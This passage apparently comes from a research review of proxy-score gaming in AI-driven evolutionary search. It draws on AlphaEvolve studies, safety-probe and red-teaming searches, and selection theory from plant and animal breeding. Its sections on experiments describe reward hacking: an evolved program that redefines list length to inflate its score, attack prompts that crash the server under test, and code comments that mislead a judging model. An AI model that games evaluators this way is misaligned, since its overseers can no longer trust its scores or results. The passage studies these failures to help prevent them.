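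Users can restrict what the search can change and what information its code receives. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve may rewrite only one function, which receives a fixed list of numbers describing the mathematical object and returns a ranking. Everything else belongs to the fixed evaluator. The paper still calls correctness "inseparable from the specification of the scoring function", and these restrictions do not correct a score that measures the wrong quantity.

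### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* gives the fullest account of how people deal with such exploits. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how outside experts used AlphaEvolve. After spending nine months developing a web interface for it with Google DeepMind colleagues, they gave access to 11 mathematicians, all faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe. Some rarely wrote code. Each had a 45-minute introduction and could then run experiments on any problem. Over three months, the mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each, in combinatorics, geometry and probability. The researchers interviewed participants after three or four weeks, collected their messages from a shared discussion channel and logged every experiment.

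Most participants began with a short description of their problem. An assistant based on a language model turned it into a full problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function, which the user could edit. The language model therefore helped define the proxy score itself. Internal tests had shown that both the user's description and the assistant's code were sometimes wrong at first, so the interface let users test the evaluation function on a small scale before starting a long run. A critique agent, another language model, also checked the setup for patterns that had previously led to exploits.

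Choosing a score was difficult even without coding errors. One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions could not guide the search, because a near miss scored no better than a poor attempt. The participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit, although the participant warned that slicing 99 per cent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. They considered penalising missed edges heavily.

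A simple formula reproduces the difficulty. Suppose the search minimises k + cm, where k is the number of cuts, m is the number of missed edges and c is the penalty for each missed edge. Six cuts that slice every edge score 6. If c is 0.3, five cuts that miss two edges score 5.6, so the search ranks an arrangement that does not solve the problem above one that does. If c is 1, the five cuts score 7 and the complete solution wins. But a very high penalty brings back the original trouble, because almost any step away from a complete solution then makes the score much worse. A smoother score guides the search better, but it also rewards candidates for something other than what the mathematician asked for.

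Participants checked a run several times on the first day, then usually once a day, though they sometimes let several days pass. If a run produces 20,000 programs in four days, about 5,000 appear between daily checks, and nobody reads them. The mathematicians looked mainly at the chart of the best score and at the constructions the programs had produced, such as sets of points, often shown as pictures. They also used short summaries written by a language model.

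In the interactive searches where a person picks the best of nine candidates, the pick changes which candidates reproduce, and the search continues. Mathematicians who found an exploit instead usually repaired the evaluation function and started a new run. One participant's record for a problem about matrices shows a series of short runs, each with a modified setup, before the first run that lasted several days. The participants used early runs to find out what was wrong with the score.

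Reward hacking was a frequent failure in these experiments. One experiment produced the program that redefined the length of a list, which it did by creating a new type of list. AlphaEvolve programs are in Python, where a new type can have its own definition of length. An evaluator that rewards long lists by calling Python's length function would get whatever number the list's type specifies, so a list of five items could count as a list of 500. This leaves the evaluator's code unchanged, so a rule against editing the evaluator doesn't prevent it.

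The critique agent caught many familiar problems before a run began, and users found it helpful, but exploits still commonly appeared once evolution was under way. One would expect this from a list of known patterns, because selection favours exploits that the list leaves out. The critique agent checks only the setup, whereas the pipeline in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) also has an agent that inspects the candidates. One participant said that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". The score chart is a poor guide to whether this is happening, since a successful exploit and a mathematical advance both appear on it as a jump.

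The study is qualitative, and the researchers used their logs only as context for the interviews. It does not report how many of the 2,300 experiments contained an exploit, how long exploits took to appear, or what share of them the critique agent prevented. The researchers work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve and had little reason to exaggerate its failures, which makes the word "frequent" more credible. It is less clear how far the participants' experience applies to other users, because they had no strict limits on computing, could easily start another run, and worked on problems whose solutions a computer can largely check. The study also led to several published mathematical papers, so repeated inspection and repair can produce real results when the inspector is an expert who can recognise them.

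### A search over 2,500 classifiers

The mathematicians judged progress largely by eye, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, had numbers to compare with the score their search was optimising. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. Theirs had to flag requests to Gemini, Google's language model, for help with a cyber attack, without flagging harmless ones. They gave AlphaEvolve a simple existing design, an attention probe, and it generated and tested about 2,500 designs in a single large run.

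The evaluator trained each probe, measured several error rates, multiplied each by a weight and used the largest result as the score to minimise. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 200 and missed attacks had a weight of 4, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent counted as much as missing 5 per cent of attacks. The score left out some kinds of input the researchers also cared about, including jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

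The researchers retrained two designs from the run, one early and one final, on a broader set of examples. They then put both through the same tests as the starting design.

| Error rate in later tests | Counted in the search's score? | Starting design | Early design | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | Yes | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Attacks missed in very long inputs | Yes | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
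| Known jailbreaks missed | No | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| Attacks missed after a language model had rewritten them | No | 43.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| Weighted error over all tests | No | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The search reduced the overall error. The starting design missed most attacks in very long inputs and the final design missed few, though this improvement may be overstated because the evaluator had used some of the long-input data that the researchers otherwise reserved for testing. But the early design missed 42 per cent of known jailbreaks, compared with 2 per cent for the starting design, and the search's score did not reflect this.

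The jailbreak figures are more likely to reflect drift than selection for an exploit. The score neither rewarded nor penalised the detection of jailbreaks, so detection could improve or worsen as a side effect of other changes. An exploit that raised the score should have become more entrenched as the run went on, but the miss rate fell from 42 to 11 per cent by the end. The result is a problem for someone who relies on the probe, whichever explanation is correct.

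The run closed about half the gap in test error between the starting design and a perfect probe, using the search's weighting. In the later comparison, which used different weights, the error fell from 3.5 to 2.5 per cent, less than a third of the way to zero. The two figures are hard to compare directly because the weights differ, but Kramár and colleagues say that the evolved designs improved on the test measures less than they had expected from the progress of the run.

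The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to noise. A probe's error depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, and they believe that a large early improvement came from lucky starts. If 2,500 designs were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best score would still be about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. The researchers reduced the noise by training each design from several starts, and they simulated a simplified search to work out how much computing to devote to this.

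A program that scores well by chance does not pass that luck on to its children. But if the database keeps the score from a single evaluation, the program holds its high rank and continues to serve as a parent. If a program can set its own random seed, a lucky seed becomes part of its code, and the error in its score becomes fixed and heritable.

The clearest case of reward hacking in the paper came from separate AlphaEvolve runs that the researchers used to improve the prompts that generate test attacks. The evaluator counted an attempt as successful if the system under test failed to block it, and a missing reply also counted as a success. The search sometimes found inputs that crashed the server. The researchers largely solved the problem by changing the rule to count a missing reply as a failure, but they found that surprising failures of this sort were common. They recommend starting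 with small runs, comparing the results with measures outside the score, and finding out why those measures lag behind before starting a larger run.

Late in the search for probe designs, the best programs began to contain strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers suspect the cause was one of their prompts, which had asked the language model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of, rather than a breakdown in the search. The comments could not have raised the score directly, because a computer ignores comments when it runs a program.

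### When a language model reads the candidates

Comments in code can affect the score when the evaluator is a language model. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle requires, to fill an archive with puzzles covering many combinations of skills. In one experiment, which began with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed several advanced skills as required when the code was simple and unrelated. The labelling model copied these skills into its labels. The archive appeared to fill with varied and sophisticated puzzles, but most of the variety was in the comments. Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

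A language model can judge qualities that nobody knows how to measure with a program, but anything in the text it reads can influence its judgement, including a candidate's description of itself. Researchers usually hope that asking narrower questions will make the judgement more reliable. *Evolution without an Oracle* bases an evolutionary search called MADE on this idea.

MADE first has a language model break the user's request into a list of requirements. For a chart, the vague question of whether it is good becomes a series of questions such as whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. A second model, the judge, examines the finished product and marks each requirement as met (1) or not met (0). With k requirements, the score is

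P = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)/k,

where vᵢ is the mark for requirement i. The judge also explains in words what is missing. The better half of the population become parents, and a third model revises them in response to the judge's comments. The best candidates survive unchanged. The search stops when a candidate meets every requirement or when it has run for the allotted number of rounds.

The list limits how much the judge's mistakes can change a score. No candidate can score above 1, and a mistake about one of ten requirements changes the score by at most 0.1. If the judge gave a single overall mark, a general preference for long or confident answers could affect the score more. However, a quality missing from the list does not affect the score. If none of the ten requirements mentions legibility, a chart with pale yellow text on a white background can score 1, and the search will then stop under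 its own rule.

The researchers tested MADE on four sets of tasks, with a population of four and three rounds of evolution. In software development, it met 61.9 per cent of the requirements when they counted those that depend on earlier ones, compared with 39.9 per cent for the best competing system. The best candidates in MADE's initial population met 48.5 per cent before any selection, so evolution accounts for a little over half of the lead.

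The share of tasks solved completely, by contrast, fell from 3.64 per cent in the initial population to 1.82 per cent after three rounds, while the best competitor reached 5.45 per cent. These percentages match two, one and three tasks out of 55, so the whole decline may be a single task, which is too little to establish proxy gaming. The safer conclusion is that three rounds of evolution produced many more partial successes and no sign of more complete ones.

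Results on the other tasks look better but call for caution. On a test of abstract abilities such as planning and reasoning, the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but the judge agent gave those scores, and the search had been selecting for high scores from that agent. The judge agent also scored chart drawing, which improved from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100, although there it compared each chart with a reference image. On difficult instructions with many constraints, the share of answers that met all of them rose from 72 to 95 per cent.

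These results include no human ratings. To test the judge's consistency, the researchers had it score the same charts repeatedly with more randomness in its answers, and score charts distorted by noise and rescaling. Agreement between repeated scores was high, at 0.90 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This shows that the noise z in the judge's scores is small, but it doesn't measure the systematic error b. The researchers also find it reassuring that the judge was most consistent about the candidates it scored highest, but scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary, and a judge can be consistently wrong about an exploit.

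The judge's written comments also helped, as the chart-drawing score fell from 59.9 to 54.3 without them. The revising model can use the comments to learn what the judge objects to, which is useful when the objections are sound. But the comments would be just as useful for learning what the judge overlooks. With four candidates and three rounds, MADE examined at most 16 candidates per task, far too few to show whether the model would learn this over a run as long as AlphaEvolve's.

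### Reward models and comparisons

A reward model is a language model trained on people's rankings to score any text. It is a learned surrogate, usually based on far more data than one person's session could supply. It can still be wrong, even on ordinary text, in ways that only optimisation reveals. Dharna and colleagues retell an incident at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team accidentally trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. When given any story to continue, the language model steered it towards a wedding party. Christiano's explanation was that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and scored weddings more confidently than other happy events. A reader might well rate one such story highly, but every story ended the same way, and a reward model that scores texts one at a time cannot detect that.

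Unusual inputs cause a different problem, which appeared in Rainbow Teaming. This evolutionary search tested the safety of language models by finding many different prompts that lead a model to give unsafe replies, so that developers could correct the weaknesses. It kept the prompts in a MAP-Elites archive, with one cell for each type of prompt. Its proxy score was the probability, according to a reward model, that the reply was unsafe.

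Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search produced prompts so unlike normal text that they confused both the reward model and the model under test. The reward model began to classify safe replies as unsafe, so prompts that did not work scored highly and filled the archive. MAP-Elites maintains variety among its candidates, but all the cells here used the same reward model, so a mistake in that model could raise scores in every cell.

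The team replaced the score with a judge that compares candidates, and Samvelyan reports, without giving figures, that it held up better against this kind of exploitation. It isn't obvious why comparison should help, since selection by rank already compares scores. If a reward model gives a safe reply 0.9 and an unsafe one 0.8, the wrong candidate wins. Any advantage must come from the judge seeing both replies together. A safe reply that looks suspicious on its own may look harmless next to one that is actually unsafe. An archive suits such comparisons because each new candidate is compared with one that has already won its cell. If that earlier candidate won through the same mistake, though, the judge has no sound example to compare the new one with.

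*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a reinforcement learning setup in which a judge sees two solutions to the same problem and picks the better one, which earns a reward of 1 while the other earns 0. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would keep the judge from falling for a persuasive wrong one. Instead, the model in training learned to exploit this judge faster than it learned to exploit a judge that assessed solutions one at a time. It became better at winning the judge's preference, but the judge was responding to things other than correctness.

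That experiment was preliminary and trained one model rather than evolving a population, so it does not refute Samvelyan's experience. The results may differ because a judge forced to choose between two wrong solutions will reward the more convincing one, whereas it could reject both if it scored them separately.

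## How the population moves away from human judgement between ratings

While the program selects on the proxy score P, the population's average human judgement H rises or falls depending on whether candidates with higher H leave more or fewer offspring. Plant and animal breeders have long faced the same problem. When they select for a trait they can measure, such as milk yield, other traits change too, sometimes for the worse. Quantitative genetics, the study of measurable inherited traits, has equations for these changes. They apply to any population whose members reproduce at different rates, including programs or page layouts.

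### The Price equation

The most general of these equations comes from George Price, who took up evolutionary theory after working as a chemist and a science journalist. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. In words, the change in the average of a trait from parents to offspring equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, plus the average difference between offspring and their parents, with each parent weighted by its reproductive success. With H as the trait,

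change in mean H = Cov(w, H) + E(wδ).

Here w is a candidate's relative fitness, its number of offspring divided by the population average, so w averages 1. E is the average over all parents, and δ is the average H of a candidate's offspring minus the candidate's own H.

A parent with w = 5 counts five times in the next generation, so the offspring's average H is E(w(H + δ)). Subtracting the parents' average, E(H), leaves E(wH) − E(H) + E(wδ). Because E(w) = 1, the difference E(wH) − E(H) equals E(wH) − E(w)E(H), which is the covariance of w and H.

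Suppose ten candidates have an average H of 5. The two with the highest proxy scores have H values of 4 and 7 and leave five exact copies each, while the other eight leave none. Then E(wH) is (5 × 4 + 5 × 7)/10 = 5.5, and the covariance is 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. The next generation has five candidates with an H of 4 and five with an H of 7, so the average rises by 0.5 to 5.5, matching the covariance.

The proxy score P does not appear in the equation and matters only because the program gives more offspring to candidates with a high P. Mean H rises if those candidates also tend to have a high H, and falls if they tend to have a low H.

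The same equation applies to the proxy gap G = P − H. When offspring are exact copies, the average gap changes by Cov(w, G), so it grows whenever candidates with larger gaps leave more offspring. A systematic error that parents pass on increases the average gap in every generation. Offspring do not inherit luck, so the term E(wδ) cancels any increase that comes from it.

Gardner calls Cov(w, H) the selection part of the change and E(wδ) the transmission part. In evolutionary search, the transmission part includes the effects of mutation and crossover. Random mutations usually make it negative for H, since most random changes to a working design make the design worse. If a language model writes the changes and has read what the user wants, the transmission part might be positive, and mean H could then rise even while selection pushes it down.

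Price's equation is an identity, which limits its use for forecasting. Van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to saying that a football team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing by itself but values it as a completely general definition of selection. In a search, Cov(w, H) can change from one generation to the next, and H is unknown for most candidates, so a forecast over ten generations needs further assumptions.

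### The breeder's equation

Breeders make these assumptions about inheritance. According to Robertson's secondary theorem, which *The ‘algebra of evolution’* sets out, the change that selection causes in a trait between generations equals the genetic covariance between the trait and relative fitness. The word "genetic" restricts the calculation to the part of the trait that parents pass on. When breeders select on the trait itself, the theorem reduces to the breeder's equation, as *Dynamical BLUP modeling of reaction norm evolution* shows in a few steps:

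R = h²S.

R is the response, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S is the selection differential, the average of the selected parents minus that of the whole population. The heritability h² is the inherited share of the variation. If a breeder selects plants that average 10 cm taller than the population and h² is 0.4, the next generation will average 4 cm taller.

For a trait z that changes because selection acts on a different score P, the corresponding formula is

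R(z) = i × Cov(z, P)/σ,

where Cov(z, P) is again the genetic covariance, σ is the standard deviation of P, and i is the selection intensity. The intensity is the selection differential of P in standard deviations. If P has a normal distribution and the program keeps the top 20 per cent, the selected parents are on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so i = 1.40.

Breeders who follow many traits at once use a multivariate version, ΔZ = Gβ. Here G is a table of genetic variances and covariances, and β lists the strength of direct selection on each trait. *Analysis of historical selection in winter wheat* works backwards from this equation to estimate how past breeders selected. The formula for R(z) is the special case in which selection acts on a single score.

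### A good quality and a flattering feature

Suppose the candidates are short texts and a language model scores them. Each text has a quality q, which covers everything readers value in its content, and a feature f, the confidence of its wording. The scale for f has its zero at the level of confidence that readers like best. They hardly notice small departures from it but strongly dislike large ones. The language model simply gives more points for more confidence. In formulas,

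P = q + f, and H = q − f².

In the first generation q and f both average 0. They are independent, normally distributed and fully heritable, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The variance of P is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118. The covariance of q with P is 1 and that of f with P is 0.25. If the program keeps the top 20 per cent as parents, each generation changes the averages by

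- 1.40 × 1/1.118, or about 1.25, for q
- 1.40 × 0.25/1.118, or about 0.31, for f.

Most of the selection therefore acts on real quality, and flattery accounts for only a fifth of the rise in P. If both variances stay the same, after g generations mean P is about 1.57g and mean H is about 1.25g − 0.098g². The average of f² also includes the variance of f, but these figures omit it because it is a constant 0.25 and doesn't affect how H changes.

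| Generation | Mean q | Mean f | Mean P | Mean H | Correlation of P and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 15.7 | 2.7 | −0.15 |
| 15 | 18.8 | 4.7 | 23.5 | −3.3 | −0.25 |

The population's quality by human judgement peaks near generation 6, returns to its starting level just before generation 13 and then keeps falling. The proxy score P rises by the same amount in every generation, so a chart of P does not show this peak. The average gap between the proxy score and human judgement is about 4 after five generations, 13 after ten and 27 after fifteen.

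The covariance between P and H explains the turn. With m for the mean of f, it works out at

Cov(P, H) = Var(q) − Cov(f, f²) = 1 − m/2.

At the start m is 0, and a text that scores higher is usually better. The covariance falls to zero when m reaches 2, between generations 6 and 7. Beyond that point, the extra confidence of a high-scoring text lowers readers' ratings more than its extra quality raises them, so selection on P lowers H. The language model's error has been the same from the beginning, but it did little damage at first because readers take only about a tenth of a point off texts with an f of 0.3.

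A person who rated the texts only at generations 0 and 10 would see a 2.7-point improvement, but would not know that the texts had been better at generation 6 and were getting worse.

### How far the example depends on its assumptions

The model's numbers are illustrative, not estimates from any real search. The rise and later fall in mean H depend on the assumption that the harm from f grows faster than f itself, as with empty space in a page layout, which does little harm in small amounts and a lot in large ones. If the harm were proportional to f, with H = q − f, mean H would rise by 0.94 points per generation for as long as the variation lasted, and the exploit would only slow the improvement. With H = q − 5f, mean H would fall by 0.31 points per generation from the start.

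The assumption of constant variance is more doubtful. By generation 15, the average text is almost 19 standard deviations better in quality than the average at the start. A search could only get that far if mutation kept supplying new variation. In practice, selection uses up variation, so the response to selection shrinks.

If the standard deviations of q and f both shrink by 10 per cent per generation, the population goes through the same combinations of q and f, but more slowly. Mean H reaches the same peak of 4.0, at about generation 10 instead of 6. It is still 3.8 at generation 15 and settles at 2.7. If they shrink by 20 per cent, the population runs out of variation before it reaches the peak, and mean H levels off at 3.8 without falling. Shrinking variance therefore limits the damage but also stops real improvement.

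The problem is worse if quality stops varying first. This could easily happen, because a program's comments can always become more flattering, even after its answer is right and can't be improved. If q no longer varies, differences in P come entirely from f, and mean f rises by 1.40 × 0.5 = 0.70 per generation, more than twice as fast as before. Mean H then falls in every generation once f is above zero.

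Real features also have limits. An empty page cannot become emptier, so a population selected for empty space will stop somewhere near the highest P available. Jin (2005), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, calls such an end point a false optimum if it is an optimum of the approximate score but not of the original fitness function.

### How quickly one exploit takes over

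In the example, flattery increases by small steps across the whole population. An exploit, such as redefining the length of a list, can also arise in a single candidate and give it a higher score than any candidate without an exploit. The takeover time is the number of generations it takes for that candidate's descendants to fill the population.

It is easy to calculate for tournament selection, a common method in which the program draws s candidates at random and makes the one with the highest score a parent. Goldberg and Deb derived the approximation

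takeover time = (ln N + ln ln N)/ln s,

where N is the population size. The reasoning behind it is simple. A candidate without the exploit can win a tournament only if none of the s contestants has it. If x is the share of the population without the exploit, the share in the next generation will therefore be x^s on average, assuming that offspring are copies of the winners. The share starts at 1 − 1/N. Solving for the generation at which it has dropped to 1/N, or one remaining candidate, gives the formula.

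For N = 100 and s = 2, the takeover time is (4.61 + 1.53)/0.69, or about 9 generations. The expected number of candidates with the exploit grows as follows:

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the exploit, out of 100 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 28 | 47 | 72 | 92 | 99 |

If a person rates candidates every ten generations, the exploit could be absent at one rating and present in almost every candidate at the next. Five generations after the first rating, only about a quarter of the candidates would have it.

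A larger population gives little protection because the takeover time grows only with the logarithm of population size. With 1,000 candidates, it is about 13 generations. Stronger selection shortens it considerably. In a population of 100, takeover takes about 4 generations with tournaments of five, and 3 if the top 20 per cent are kept. In the latter case, one carrier leaves 5 copies, those leave 25, and copies then take all 20 places in the next selection.

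The formula describes an average and the worst case for the user. A new exploit may disappear by chance while it is still rare. With tournaments of two, its first carrier leaves about two offspring on average but sometimes none, and its line dies out early roughly one time in five. Mutation can also break an exploit as it passes from parent to child. An exploit that raises the score by less than the usual differences between candidates will lose many tournaments and spread more slowly.

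### Why a later rating cannot bring back what has died out

A rating changes which existing candidates reproduce. In the Price equation, Cov(w, H) is zero if every candidate has the same H, whatever values of w the person's choices produce. If every page layout has its text squeezed into one corner, the person can pick the least bad one, but no choice restores the readable layouts that stopped reproducing four generations earlier.

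If offspring are copies with small changes, an exploit that takes over completely leaves the whole population descended from one candidate. That candidate's other features spread too, whatever their merit, and features that evolved in other lineages, such as a good colour scheme, disappear. Crossover reduces this loss by moving the exploit into candidates with different ancestors, but it does not stop the exploit from spreading.

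Mutation may recreate what the population has lost, but the chance depends heavily on how many changes must happen at once. Suppose each bit has a 1% chance of flipping in each offspring. If flipping one particular bit removes the exploit, a population of 100 will produce about one such candidate per generation. If five particular bits must flip together, it will produce one about every hundred million generations.

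Between ratings, mutation restores some candidates without the exploit, but selection removes these too. With tournaments of two, a lone candidate without the exploit wins only if the program draws it twice for the same tournament, which is expected to happen 0.01 times in 100 tournaments. These candidates therefore do not accumulate. There may be one or two at any moment, and a person who looks at nine candidates out of 100 will probably miss them.

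Breeding simulations show how much variation a population can lose in this way. Neyhart, Tiede and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection*, simulated 15 cycles of barley breeding with 100 genes that affected the selected trait. About 10 per cent of them had only one variant left after one cycle, and about 70 per cent after 15 cycles. The total was similar whether or not the breeders kept updating the model that guided selection. But progress stopped much earlier without updates, so the researchers infer that the population lost the better variant of more genes. If so, a better model in cycle 16 could not have recovered those variants, because the simulation had no mutation.

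### Prediction accuracy in plant and animal breeding

The barley simulation concerned genomic selection, a breeding method with the same structure as evolutionary search under a surrogate. Breeders measure a trait in a training population, record thousands of genetic markers for each plant or animal, and fit a statistical model that predicts the trait from the markers. They can then choose parents from their DNA alone, without waiting for the trait to appear, and can repeat this for several generations before measuring anything again. The predicted value corresponds to P and the true genetic value to H. Accuracy is the correlation between the two, which the last column of the table gives for q and f.

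In *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, Rivera-Poulsen, Polzer and colleagues (2025) tested this in the field. They trained a model on 419 lines from two traditional European varieties, measured in 2018 and 2019, and used it for three cycles of selection in one of the varieties. They aimed to increase yield while keeping plant height and flowering time at intermediate values. In 2023 and 2024 they grew lines from every cycle side by side. They also checked how well the model would have predicted yield with measurements from the previous cycles added to its training data.

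| Cycle | Lines tested | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, updated model | Yield (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 0.67 | – | 16.90 |
| 1 | 70 | 0.40 | – | 17.95 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 18.25 |
| 3 | 28 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 18.55 |

The original model's accuracy fell by more than half in two cycles. The recovery in cycle 3 may be due to chance, since it is based on 28 lines and the researchers warn that the estimates have large errors. Updating the model helped in both cycles where they could test it, although the conditions were favourable. The new training data came from the same fields and years as the lines to be predicted, and the updated models were not used to choose parents.

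Yield kept rising despite the lower accuracy. It increased by 6 per cent in the first cycle, when the breeders chose among lines they had already measured, and by about 2 per cent in each of the next two, when they relied on predictions alone. The slowdown came partly from the lower accuracy and partly from the first selection, which kept just nine lines and removed much of the variation. Selecting on even a poor proxy score can produce real gains as long as the score stays positively correlated with the true value.

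Height and flowering time changed too, although the selection formula was supposed to hold them steady. By cycle 3 the plants were about 13 cm taller and flowered more than two days later. Both traits were correlated with yield, so selecting for yield changed them too, as the formula for R(z) predicts. The selection formula penalised unusual heights, but it measured them from the current cycle's average, so it didn't penalise a shift in the average itself. A person who judges each generation only against itself would miss a gradual change for the same reason.

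Results from livestock are similar. Wolc, Arango and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*, followed 16 traits in a commercial line of laying hens. A model trained on one generation had an accuracy of 0.43 in the next and 0.33 in the one after. Adding the intermediate generation to the training data raised accuracy in the later generation to 0.49. The researchers recommend retraining in every generation. The decline can be slower with more training data. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* cites a study of commercial pigs by Hollifield and colleagues in which accuracy fell by 19 per cent for growth and 41 per cent for fitness traits over nine generations.

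*Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* describes two changes in the population that contribute to the decline. The candidates become less closely related to the animals that trained the model. Reproduction also reshuffles the DNA, so the markers, most of which have no effect of their own, stop being reliable signs of nearby genes. In the paper's simulations, accuracy fell more slowly when the researchers gave the model the genes responsible for most of the variation and let it treat them separately from the ordinary markers. A proxy score should likewise stay accurate longer if it measures the causes of quality rather than things that merely accompany it.

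Selection can make the model less accurate even without exploiting its errors, so the whole decline should not be attributed to exploitation. Müller, Schopp and Melchinger (2017), in *Persistency of Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain in Synthetic Populations*, simulated 30 cycles of maize breeding in which the best 10 of 100 plants reproduced and nobody updated the model. Accuracy fell from between 0.7 and 0.8 to about 0.1. They then repeated the early cycles with parents chosen by their true values, which a simulation can reveal, and with parents chosen at random. Accuracy fell much more slowly under random choice, so selection speeds up the decline. But it fell about as fast under selection on true values, which cannot favour the model's mistakes, as under selection on the model's predictions.

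Selection of either kind reduces variation and changes which genes occur together, and this alone makes an old model less accurate. In the q and f example, by contrast, if the program selected texts on H itself and the variances stayed constant, mean f would stay near zero and the correlation between P and H near 0.84. Because accuracy can fall without gaming, a fall is a warning that P no longer ranks the candidates well, but it is not proof of proxy gaming.

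Accuracy can also collapse well before the true value is affected. In the barley simulation, the accuracy of the model without updates dropped steeply from the first cycles. Until about the fifth cycle, its population's true value still kept pace with that of populations whose models were updated, and it stopped rising at around the eighth. In the table for q and f, the correlation has fallen to 0.10 by generation 5, when mean H is close to its maximum.

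After that, true value levelled off in both breeding simulations, whereas mean H in the example falls. The simulated traits were sums of separate gene effects, so no gene variant could be good in moderation and harmful in excess. Selection with a useless model was therefore close to random and caused neither progress nor systematic decline. Selection lowers H steadily only if the correlation between P and H becomes negative, as apparently happened with the fluorescent proteins in *Janus*.

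## How strong selection can be before it stops helping

In the example of the flattering texts, stronger selection only makes mean H peak earlier. If the program kept the top half of the texts instead of the top fifth, mean H would still peak at 4.0, but near generation 11 instead of generation 6. A shorter rating interval could therefore make up for stronger selection. But even within a single generation, the fewer parents a program keeps, the more their selection depends on errors in their scores. Past a certain point, stricter selection slows the search or cancels its gains.

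### The winner's curse

Suppose the quality H of 100 candidates follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy score P adds independent noise from the same distribution to H. Although the noise averages zero across candidates, the top scorer's noise is usually positive, because luck helps a candidate come top. This effect is known as the winner's curse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score is real. When H and the noise both average zero,

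expected H = P × Var(H)/(Var(H) + Var(noise)).

Here the two variances are equal, so half of the winner's score is quality and half is luck.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

As the number of candidates grows, the winner's quality rises by smaller and smaller steps. Its error also grows, and it falls further short of the best candidate available. With twice as much noise, only a fifth of the winner's score would reflect its quality, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would have a score of 5.6 and a quality of 1.1.

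With noise of this kind, stricter selection always raises the expected quality of the chosen candidates within one generation. The top 20 of the 100 candidates average about 1.0 in quality, compared with 1.8 for the top scorer alone. If nothing else mattered, a program should breed each generation from only the top scorer.

### The luckiest instead of the fittest

Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, studied what happens when strict selection on a noisy score continues for many generations. Their model has three steps:

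1. Each of N offspring inherits its parent's quality, changed by a random mutation.
2. Each offspring gets a score, which is its quality plus noise drawn afresh.
3. The K offspring with the highest scores become parents. Each has N/K offspring, which inherit its quality but not its noise.

The paper calls the inherited quality the genotype and the noisy score the phenotype. They correspond to H and P. The strength of selection is

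γ = log K/log N,

so that K = N^γ. A low γ means strong selection. In a population of 100,000, a γ of 0.8 leaves 10,000 parents, 0.5 leaves 316, and 0.2 leaves only 10. Keeping a fixed share of the population does not fix γ: the top 20 per cent corresponds to 0.65 when N is 100 and to 0.86 when N is 100,000.

Talyigás and colleagues found that stronger selection (lower γ) makes quality rise faster until γ reaches a critical value. Below that value, stronger selection slows the rise. They call the regime above the critical value "selection of the fittest" and the one below it "selection of the luckiest". In a very large population, the offspring with the best genotype always becomes a parent under selection of the fittest and never does under selection of the luckiest.

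Suppose, for example, that 50,000 offspring have a quality of 5 and ten have a quality of 10. Noise raises half of all scores, and the chance of a boost larger than x points halves each time x increases by one. The program keeps every offspring that scores above a certain threshold.

| Score needed | Ordinary offspring kept | Exceptional offspring kept | Exceptional share of parents |
|---|---|---|---|
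| 5 | 25,000 | 9.8 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 781 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 15 | 24 | 0.16 | 0.6% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 makes the exceptional offspring a much larger share of the parents. Raising it again to 15 does not increase their share, because they now need luck as well. They still need five points less luck than ordinary offspring, so their relative advantage is unchanged. But the expected number of exceptional parents drops from five to 0.16, and about 85 per cent of the time there are none to produce the next generation.

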